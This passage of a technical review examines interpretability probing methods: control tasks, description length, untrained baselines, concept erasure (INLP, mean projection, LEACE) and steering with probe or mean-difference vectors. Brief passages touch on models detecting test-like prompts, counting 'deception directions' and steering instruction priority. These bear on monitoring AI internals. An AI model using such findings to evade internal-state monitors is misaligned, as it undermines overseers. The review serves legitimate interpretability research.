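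The empirical evidence that the two criteria agree is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz scored more than 10,000 probe settings by both and report that the criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16. They argue that switching between accuracy and loss within a single criterion gives correlations just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18. Those low correlations seem more like a reason to distrust all of these rankings than evidence that the criteria agree.

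### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe partly on the effort needed to predict the labels. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. If both had the same trained probe, Alice would need −log₂ p bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability p, so the total would be the probe's loss. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it to him.

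In one version, the sender transmits the probe's weights, using fewer bits for those whose exact values matter little. In the other, called online coding, the sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe. The sender and receiver then each train a probe on those labels, use it to encode and decode the next portion, and retrain on everything sent so far. If a probe can learn a pattern from a few examples, the rest of the message takes fewer bits.

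Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo tagging experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers and was among the least selective. The code lengths below come from the first version.

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Real code (kilobits) | Control code (kilobits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

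At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, which makes sense because the real labels depend on context and the random ones don't. Encoding the random labels still took 64 per cent more bits. At this layer, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while ranking them by code length gave the right order for all ten.

Description length also ranks layer 1 above layer 2 for the real task, the opposite of the ranking by selectivity. A layer gets a shorter description length when the labels are easy to predict from it by any route, including word identity, whereas easy access to word identity lowers its selectivity, so neither ranking is simply the correct one. Hewitt and colleagues point out that description length still depends on which kind of probe Alice and Bob agree to use.

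### Untrained networks as a baseline

Running a probe on an untrained network is another way to measure how much its accuracy depends on what the model has learned. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. On a larger tagging dataset, a probe reached 91.3 per cent accuracy from the word vectors alone, 95.7 from the random network, and 97.8 from the trained first layer. Random mixing of neighbouring words thus provided about two thirds of the improvement over word vectors. Training added the remaining 2.1 points, roughly halving the number of errors made with the random network.

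Training sometimes barely improves a probe's score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that a linear probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained molecule-generating network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so training had changed it in ways the probe didn't detect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons a standard statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which an ordinary brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Comparing against one random network may not be enough. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which compares models of brain recordings with untrained copies, found that two random initialisations of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115. A trained model's lead of a few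 hundredths over a single untrained copy could easily be due to chance.

Control tasks and untrained networks can also give conflicting results. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) replaced the usual probe with a learned prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input so that GPT-2 outputs the label itself.

| Probe | Real labels, trained GPT-2 (%) | Real labels, random GPT-2 (%) | Control labels, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control labels, random GPT-2 (%) |
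| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

On the random network, prompting scored barely above the 12.58 per cent achieved by always guessing the most common label, so it seemed to learn almost nothing by itself. Yet with the trained network it scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, which made it the least selective of the three. Li, Cotterell and Sachan conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, and their figures support this.

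They also prefer prompting as the more selective method in practice, which is harder to accept. A prefix affects the output through all of the model's layers. Those layers hinder it in a random network, but in a trained one they evidently help it learn even arbitrary labels. Its failure on the random network therefore doesn't show that it learns little when the model is trained.

### How researchers build controls now

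A control is most useful when it preserves the shortcut a probe might use and removes all other information. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the shortcut was word identity. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's, it was an activation's position in the chain of reasoning.

Besides the position-matched control described earlier, which shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, they built a control that assigns each position a random label shared by all its activations. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the position, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes had to identify the word. Selectivity here is the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's. Against the random position labels, it averaged 0.221 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.197 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Against the position-matched control, it averaged 0.284 and 0.263 and was positive for all 50 probes at the two main layers.

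One of those 50 results, though, is positive because the control probe happened to fall below chance. On a causal judgement task, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of only 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042. The position-matched control also shuffles labels across questions, which breaks any link between the label and the question. If activations from easy questions succeed more often, a probe that detected easy questions would pass this control. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for that.

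*Refit the Probe* (2026) addresses a similar problem in small networks that track a changing state, such as how many brackets are open. Its control gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence, so the labels still change realistically over time. The control probes did no better than guessing from position, while nearly all the probes trained on the real labels were close to perfect.

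A control can also show that a metric overstates what a probe has learned. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), multilayer probes seemed to read object colours in six models, placing the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82 per cent of the time. But control probes did as well or better in every model. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning only which colours were possible.

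Word-level controls make less sense when the word also determines the real label. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) rejects them for this reason in a study of how models count the letters in a word. The objection is fair, but it means a probe can also succeed on the real task by memorising each word's label. The natural safeguard is to test the probe on words absent from its training data.

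Besides shuffling labels, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier on short strings of characters from the input text, without using the model. If that classifier were as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy would be no evidence that the model had inferred anything. The study also compresses the activations to 64 random combinations of their values to see how much of the result remains.

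### What selectivity leaves open about directions

In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That is reasonable if "encodes" means that a probe can read the property from the activations, but selectivity doesn't measure direction. It is the difference between two accuracies, and a probe's accuracy depends only on its scores. The three readouts in the six-concept example all give the same score to any given text, so they would have the same selectivity against any given control, even though they point in different directions.

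Noise cancellation doesn't lower selectivity either. The earlier probe with weights (1, −1) points 45 degrees away from the mean difference, but it was always right on the real labels and would be right half the time on shuffled ones, so its selectivity would be as high as this control allows. The same pattern appears in real models, where Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes scored well above their controls even though their weight vectors typically lay more than 70 degrees from their activation patterns.

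A selective probe can also read information that the model does not use. Suppose training leaves one number in the activation that is 1 when a prompt looks like a test and 0 otherwise, and no later layer uses it. A linear probe could read this number perfectly, with a short description length, and would outperform probes trained on shuffled labels or on an untrained network's activations. Setting the number to zero would not change any of the model's answers.

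## What removing a property from the activations reveals

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by removing that information and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) gives this method its name. They reason that if a model uses parts of speech to predict words, it should predict words less well once it can't tell nouns from verbs. It is difficult to remove one property without changing anything else. Elazar and colleagues removed properties by deleting probes' readout directions, so the difference between those directions and where the model stores the information affects their results.

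### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks can retain properties that are useless for their task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using one of two equally large datasets. One was a sample of the full data, and the other contained only pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, about 70,000 in all. Tense can't help with the second dataset because it never varies. They then probed both sets of networks for the tense of new sentences.

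For the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, the probe's accuracy was 82.4 per cent after training on the full range of sentences and 82.2 per cent after training on the past tense alone. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In similar experiments with three other networks, and with singular and plural subjects and objects, the difference never exceeded 2.7 points.

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors, accuracy for tense was only 61 to 64 per cent, again whether or not tense had varied in training. But a probe can detect even random noise in the input. In an artificial task, a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller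 networks. Training favours information that helps with the task, but it doesn't force a network with spare capacity to discard the rest.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Elazar and colleagues removed properties with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *Null It Out* as a way to remove gender from word vectors. For a property with two values, it works as follows:

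1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Subtract from each activation h its component along the classifier's weight vector w, so that h becomes h − (w·h / w·w) w. The classifier now gives every activation the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed activations, delete its direction too, and repeat until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

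The nullspace in the name is the set of activations h for which w·h = 0, and step 2 moves each activation to the nearest point in that set. The activations then no longer vary along w, so each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones. If the property has more than two values, the classifier has a weight vector for each value, and one round can remove the directions of all these vectors.

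Any change to the activations might harm a model, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. In the first, they deleted the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage as removing the property, the damage is not evidence that the model used it. In the second, they restored the property by attaching a short vector for the correct label to each changed activation and retraining the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can explain the damage, although some of the recovery could come from the retraining. They call this second control "selectivity", but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.

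### What BERT used to predict words

The experiments used BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers each. The main experiment changed the last layer's activations, so its results concern only what the final word-prediction step uses. Before any deletion, BERT named the correct word 94 per cent of the time because that word was in its input. In the table, dependency labels describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object, and named entities include people and places.

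| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random directions deleted (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) | Word accuracy, property given back (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
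| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

The evidence that BERT uses a property is clearest for the 12 basic parts of speech. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by only 4. The errors were also the kind expected from losing this information. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removing parts of speech lowered accuracy from 78 to 4 per cent for conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 per cent for nouns. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". It put a noun or verb in place of 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the removal, and 3,982 after it.

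The evidence on dependency labels is weak because INLP deleted 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. Phrase boundaries are the best example of a property that a probe can read but the model doesn't use at this stage. Probes identified them with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the most common label, but removing them did no harm.

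Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not track a property's importance for word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word accuracy is about −0.09 (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence, because with only six properties a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The correlation also depends on the measure of importance, and is 0.58 if we count only the loss beyond what deleting random directions causes. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking properties by importance, because INLP deleted a different number of directions for each. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for their conclusion than this correlation.

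### Deleting the readout or the mean difference

INLP deletes what a probe reads in order to delete the concept. This works poorly in the earlier example with activations (s + n, n), where s is the concept and n is noise, because the perfect probe has weights (1, −1) but the concept moves the activation along (1, 0).

| Method | Activation afterwards | Best remaining AUROC | Average squared change |
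| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (s + n, n) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Delete the readout direction, (1, −1) | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Delete the mean difference, (1, 0) | (0, n) | 0.50 | 5 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 0.50 | 1 |

Deleting the readout direction prevents a probe from cancelling the noise, but half of the concept's effect remains, now spread over both numbers. A new probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.64. If we delete the mean difference instead, only noise is left and the AUROC is 0.50.

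Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, for any loss that is convex in the classifier's score, such as the logistic regression loss.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. If all the classes have the same mean activation, a linear classifier gives them all the same average score, so it can do no better than a classifier that gives every example that score.

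The converse can be shown for two classes with a logistic regression probe whose weights are all zero and whose constant is the best possible. The gradient of its expected loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ, where p is the share of examples with the concept and δ is the difference between the class means. If δ is not zero, moving the weights slightly along δ lowers the loss, so a linear probe can beat the best constant guess. Whether any linear information remains therefore depends on the mean difference, not on the direction a particular probe has found.

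*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover probes scored by AUROC. Suppose a number in the activation is always 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, the number is −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. The average is 0 in both cases, but a probe that predicts the concept from low values has an AUROC of 0.9.

The simplest way to make two means equal is to delete the component along δ. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* and called it mean projection. Belrose and colleagues then looked for the method that equalises the means with the smallest average squared change to the activations. Their answer, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated. It then deletes the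 directions that correlate with the labels and undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, the steps reduce to

h(new) = h − (w·(h − μ) / w·δ) δ

where μ is the mean of all the activations and w = Σ⁻¹δ is the direction of Fisher's discriminant. LEACE therefore needs both of the directions that this report distinguishes. It measures the concept along the readout direction and subtracts it along the mean difference. The result, apart from a constant, is the remainder e that Haufe and colleagues' formula leaves after splitting off the activation pattern.

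In the example, LEACE subtracts s from the first number and leaves the noise in both, whereas mean projection sets the first number to zero. The difference matters if the "noise" is another concept, such as happiness, that a later layer reads from the first number. Mean projection would then erase the information about happiness from that number, so the model could perform worse even if it never used the target concept.

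### Damage to correlated concepts

A concept is harder to remove when it tends to occur with something the model needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe trained to separate two classes by the widest possible margin can give weight to a correlated feature, even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. This happens if the correlated feature also separates the examples closest to the boundary, because using it widens the margin.

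Suppose a classifier predicts a person's profession from the sign of the first number in an activation, x₁, while the second number, x₂, stores gender. Because gender and profession are correlated in the data, the gender probe has weights (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Deleting the probe's direction changes the first number from x₁ to 0.64x₁ − 0.48x₂. Before the deletion, two people with x₁ = 0.5 got the same prediction whatever their gender. If their second numbers are 1 and −1, their first numbers become −0.16 and 0.8, so their predictions now differ because of gender.

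Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they trained on data in which the concept never varied, much as Ravichander and colleagues did with tense. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". The classifier didn't use negation, so INLP should not have affected it. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

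Removing negation from the activations can also remove information about contradiction, so a drop in the classifier's accuracy may not mean that it used negation. Deleting random directions is a poor check for this error, because few of them line up with the feature the classifier needs. A better check is to give the classifier the negation labels after the removal, since those labels can only partly make up for lost information about contradiction.

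Using the mean difference does not solve the problem either, because δ also includes correlated features. In the earlier example where texts with the concept were more often long, δ was (2, 0, 4), and the third number was 10 for long texts and −10 for short ones. Mean projection shrinks the contribution of length to that number from ±10 to ±2. LEACE changes the number much less, from 10 to 8 for long texts with the concept and from 10 to 12 for long texts without it. It still has to change the number because texts with and without the concept differ in average length, and the theorem requires equal means.

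### Repeating the BERT experiment

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated amnesic probing for three of the six properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They could not obtain the data for the other three. The table shows BERT's word accuracy, which was again 94.1 per cent before any deletion.

| Method | What they deleted | Dependency label (%) | Part of speech, 45 tags (%) | Part of speech, 12 tags (%) |
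| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | Property | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| INLP | Random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | Property | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Mean projection | Random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | Property | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| LEACE | Random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

With INLP, deleting random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. This reverses the original result for the 45 detailed parts of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the change largely to chance in the training of INLP's classifiers. Training took more rounds this time, so the random control also deleted more directions, 765 instead of 585, and left BERT with 4.9 per cent accuracy instead of 56.5.

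Mean projection and LEACE deleted only one direction per label, and removing the property with either method always did more damage than random deletion. The original conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech and dependency labels to predict words therefore still holds, but the effects are much smaller. The loss in accuracy fell from 87 points to 15 or 7 for dependency labels, from 82 to 29 or 23 for detailed parts of speech, and from 32 to 7 or 4 for basic ones. Removing detailed parts of speech now lowers accuracy more than removing dependency labels, the reverse of the original result.

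The pattern across kinds of words also holds. Removing basic parts of speech with LEACE lowered performance by 68 percentage points on determiners and 60 on conjunctions, but did not lower it on verbs. These figures seem to come from small samples, though, perhaps only 34 determiners and five conjunctions.

The random control is too lenient, even in the new experiments. Random directions in a 768-dimensional space usually carry little of the variation in the activations, whereas differences between class means can carry a lot. For dependency labels, the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to the originals after mean projection, compared with 0.97 after random deletion. Some of the extra damage from mean projection could therefore come from the larger change. A fairer control would match the size of the change as well as the number of directions removed.

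Nobody in these studies repeated the test on phrase boundaries, but the result probably holds. INLP tends to remove too much and still did no harm, so a method that removes less would be unlikely to find an effect.

Belrose and colleagues ran a similar comparison on each layer of BERT, using 18 part-of-speech tags. LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11, where Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect when BERT could see the word. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP instead, the largest effect was at layer 6, but INLP removed 360 dimensions there and LEACE only 17. After INLP, a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag, so INLP did more damage than LEACE and removed the property less completely.

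### What the number of rounds means

INLP often takes many rounds, and the number of rounds can overstate how many directions a model uses to store a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors and concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment with mean projection. Deleting one direction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on words associated with men or women to 50.6 per cent, and INLP took 14 rounds to reach the same level.

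INLP's later rounds evidently affected word similarity by reducing the number of dimensions, whether or not those dimensions had anything to do with gender. The vectors' agreement with human similarity ratings rose from 0.373 to 0.489 with INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one mean projection followed by 34 random deletions raised it almost as much, to 0.478 on average. The rise therefore doesn't show that the later rounds removed subtler traces of gender.

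The angle between the readout and the mean difference explains why INLP can take so many rounds. If that angle is θ, deleting the readout direction shortens the mean difference to sin θ times its previous length. In the two-number example, the concept moves the activation along a single line, but INLP takes two rounds to remove it. The first round turns the mean difference from (2, 0) into (1, 1), and the second deletes everything left in the activation, including the noise.

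Real probes are often further from the mean difference. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine of 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B. At that cosine, deleting the readout direction leaves 95 per cent of the mean difference's length. If the cosine stayed the same in every round, it would take 49 rounds to shrink the mean difference to a tenth of its original length, even if the model stored the concept along a single direction.

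When a property has several labels, INLP can delete more directions than the activations have dimensions. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' run for dependency labels, it deleted 779 directions from 768-dimensional activations. The directions overlapped, so the number of independent dimensions fell by 629.

The number of directions LEACE deletes also doesn't measure how many directions the model uses to store a property. LEACE deletes at most one fewer direction than there are labels, which is why 18 tags gave 17 dimensions. A concept with two values has only one mean difference, so LEACE deletes at most one direction, even if the model shifts the activation differently in each context. The same caution applies to any count of "deception directions" from repeated projection.

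### Nonlinear traces and backup routes

Linear classifiers can't detect a concept if the mean activation is the same with and without it, but nonlinear classifiers may still be able to. Suppose a number is 0 when the concept is absent and is equally likely to be 1 or −1 when it is present. The mean is 0 in both cases, but squaring the number reveals the concept. In the word vectors, a small nonlinear network could still identify gender with 81.6 per cent accuracy after mean projection and 85.0 per cent after 35 rounds of INLP. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can prevent nonlinear detection without damaging other information, since a model could in principle store a concept in encrypted form.

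Elazar and colleagues removed each property just before a linear prediction step, so nonlinear traces matter less for their main results. Later layers can restore a property that is removed earlier in the network. When they removed basic parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers may have used nonlinear traces, or they may have worked out the part of speech again from the identity of the word.

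The same possibility makes it hard to interpret a removal that has no effect. Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a model stays accurate while a property is suppressed, it does not need that property for the task. That seems right, but the model can still use the property normally, since it may have the second copy or other route that Barez and colleagues warn about. It may also have finished using the information before the layer where researchers remove it. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not lower accuracy, but in the hidden-word version, removing them from the middle layers did.

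Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, calculating each deletion from activations that the earlier deletions had already changed. This raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletion had no measurable effect. An older method that also equalises the means raised it to 3.24, so the apparent importance of parts of speech depends heavily on the method.

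Even LEACE seems to have removed too much from some models. In Pythia 6.9B, the error rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their frequencies alone. A model that had lost only its information about parts of speech should still be able to use those frequencies.

Removal also can't identify which direction a model uses. In the two-number example, one later component might read the concept from x₁ alone, while another reads it from x₁ − x₂. LEACE removes the concept from both readings, so a drop in performance could come from either.

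## Whether the model uses the direction a probe finds

Removal can't show which direction later layers read, so researchers also change the activation along a single direction and check whether the output changes. In most of these experiments, a vector that detected a concept well worked poorly when added to the activation.

### Why a good readout can be a poor vector to add

Suppose a component in a later layer reads the activation h with its own weight vector r, so that its input is r·h. If we add a vector v to the activation, the input becomes r·h + r·v, so v affects the component only through r·v.

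A probe's weight vector may differ from r even if both read the same concept perfectly. In the earlier example of two numbers that always share the same value, a probe might read the first number, with weights (1, 0), while the component reads the second, with weights (0, 1). Adding the probe's vector doesn't change the component's input, but adding the representation direction, a = (1, 1), changes it by 1. This works for any concept because every exact readout satisfies r·a = 1, so someone who adds the representation direction doesn't need to know which exact readout the model uses.

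Side effects are the other problem. Later components read many concepts, and a clean change moves one reading and leaves the rest alone:

rᵢ·v = 1, and rⱼ·v = 0 for every other concept j

If the components use exact readouts, the representation direction aᵢ meets this condition. A readout often fails it badly. Suppose the components read the six concepts from the earlier example with the vectors cᵢ + 3b*. Adding the first concept's readout raises that concept's reading by 10 and each of the other five by 9. Adding the first concept's representation direction, c₁ + 3a*, raises that concept's reading by 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

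Steering with a readout direction isn't always worse than steering with the representation direction. If the components read with the perpendicular vectors cᵢ, adding c₁ is as clean as adding a₁ and disturbs the activation less, because c₁ is shorter. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the representation direction. Adding anything perpendicular to all the r's to a steering vector doesn't change what the components read.

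### Steering, ablation and patching

In steering, researchers choose a layer, a vector v and a strength α, and replace the activation h with h + αv, often at every token the model generates. In ablation, they remove the activation's component along a direction, as INLP does. In activation patching, they record an activation while the model runs on an input A, then run the model on an input B and replace the corresponding activation with the recorded one. They can also patch only the component along a unit vector u and leave the rest of B's activation unchanged. After any of these changes, the later layers run as usual.

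| Intervention | New activation | What a changed output shows | What an unchanged output leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | h + αv | A push of this size along v is enough to change the output | A larger push, or the same push in another context, might work |
| Ablation | h − (u·h)u | The output depended on the component along u | The model may have another copy or another route |
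| Patching along u | h_B + (u·h_A − u·h_B)u | The difference between A and B along u is enough to change the output | The difference along u may be small, or other parts of the activation may outweigh it |

Steering and patching test sufficiency, and ablation tests necessity. A direction can pass one kind of test and fail the other. If a model averages two copies of a fact, changing one copy may change the answer, even though deleting it does no harm. A direction may also hold a constant value that every answer relies on. Deleting it would ruin the answers, but swapping its value between two inputs would do nothing, because the value is the same for both.

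### Mean differences and probe weights as steering vectors

Marks and Tegmark first used patching to decide where to intervene. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a prompt about Toronto. Three groups of activations affected the answer: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those at the last token of the prompt, which already contained the answer. They inferred that the group at the end of the statement probably represented truth.

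They added truth vectors to false statements at those tokens and subtracted them from true ones. The statements were about the meanings of Spanish words, but most of the vectors came from statements about cities or about which of two numbers is larger. In the table, 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements as true, or true ones as false, with as much confidence as if they really were. The "likely" data are texts without factual claims that end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely.

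| Training data | Vector | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
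| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Excluding the likely text, the mean difference had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap in effect was large in the 13B model but small in the 70B model.

Some of the gap may arise because the two methods add vectors that differ in length as well as direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For the mean difference, this gives δ itself. For logistic regression, it gives a vector along w whose length is the length of δ times the cosine between w and δ. If that cosine were 0.30, as in Mehrafarin and Konstas's LLaMA model, the added vector would be 30 per cent as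 long as δ and would move the activation only 9 per cent of the way along δ.

The mean difference from the likely text moved the 13B model most of the way from "false" to "true", although probes trained on that text classified truth poorly, and did worse than chance where true statements tended to be improbable. In the Spanish data, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so a push towards probable text could easily have been mistaken for a push towards "true". This is a warning about steering in general, because a vector for a property merely correlated with the intended one can evidently change a model's answers.

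Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison, with a fairer choice of strength, in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept they used 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept, and took activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They scaled the mean difference and the probe's weights to length 1, then tried 14 strengths for each concept. They chose the best strength using half of the test instructions and scored the answers to the other half. A language model rated how well each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2.

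The two vectors were about equally good detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.942 for the mean difference and 0.940 for the probe. When used for steering, the mean difference scored 0.239 and the probe scored 0.098. Each vector was applied at its own best strength, so a difference in steering strength is a much less likely explanation for the gap here. Neither steered well, though, compared with asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894.

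With sparse autoencoders, too, improving detection did not improve steering. When the researchers picked the dictionary entry that best detected each concept in the training data, instead of the entry whose description had supplied the concept, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157. But a single vector that they trained for both detection and steering did reasonably well at each, with an AUROC of 0.938 and a steering score of 0.543.

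### Three directions for one decision

The mean difference may not be the best steering vector when the examples are mixed. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when the developer's system prompt conflicts with the user's request, such as when the system prompt asks for JSON and the user asks for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of conflicts. The researchers tried to predict from the model's activations, before it began to answer, which instruction it would follow.

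The mean difference, Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression, each at its best layer, reached balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes) of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.022 between the mean difference and Fisher directions, 0.069 between the mean difference and logistic regression directions, and 0.296 between the Fisher and logistic regression directions. Pairs of random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012.

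The mean difference may mostly reflect which conflicts the model tends to resolve in favor of the system prompt. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two prompts and which side had asked for what reached 0.80, and the mean difference hardly improved on that. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore seem too generous to the mean difference when they describe the three as equivalent classifiers that point in different directions.

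The steering experiment used four of the 41 conflicts and 768 answers per setting. Without steering, Llama followed the system prompt in 13.2 per cent of the usable answers.

| Vector added at layer 12 | Usable answers that followed the system prompt (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 13.2 |
| Fisher's direction | 15.6 |
| Four single-conflict probes, one at a time (strength 5) | 11 to 26 |
| Average of the four probes (strength 5) | 39.5 |
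| Average of the four probes (strength 7) | 53.0 |

Fisher's direction separated the outcomes best but barely steered the model. The average of four logistic regression probes steered it much better than any one of them. Averaging would have this effect if each probe's weights combined a shared part with a part specific to its own conflict, because the specific parts would partly cancel. This doesn't explain why a single probe trained on all four conflicts steered less well than the average, even though the two vectors had a high cosine similarity. Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't report steering with the plain mean difference, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have beaten the average of the probes.

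The researchers also show that a broken model can look like a steered one. In one setting, automatic checks counted 27.6 per cent of answers as following the system prompt, but 98.3 per cent of all answers were loops of repeated text. They therefore counted only usable answers. This fixes the worst problem, but strong steering may then be judged on the few answers left, which are unrepresentative.

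### What determines the effect of a push

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) derives how a small push along v changes the probability that a model's next word expresses a concept. The table J has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row contains the weights that the rest of the model applies in this context to turn small changes in the activation into a change in that token's score. The rows have the same role as the vectors r above, so the product Jv lists the changes in all the scores.

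A token's probability p then changes by about p times the difference between its own score change and the average score change. Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives a covariance, which is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(c) × correlation between c and Jv

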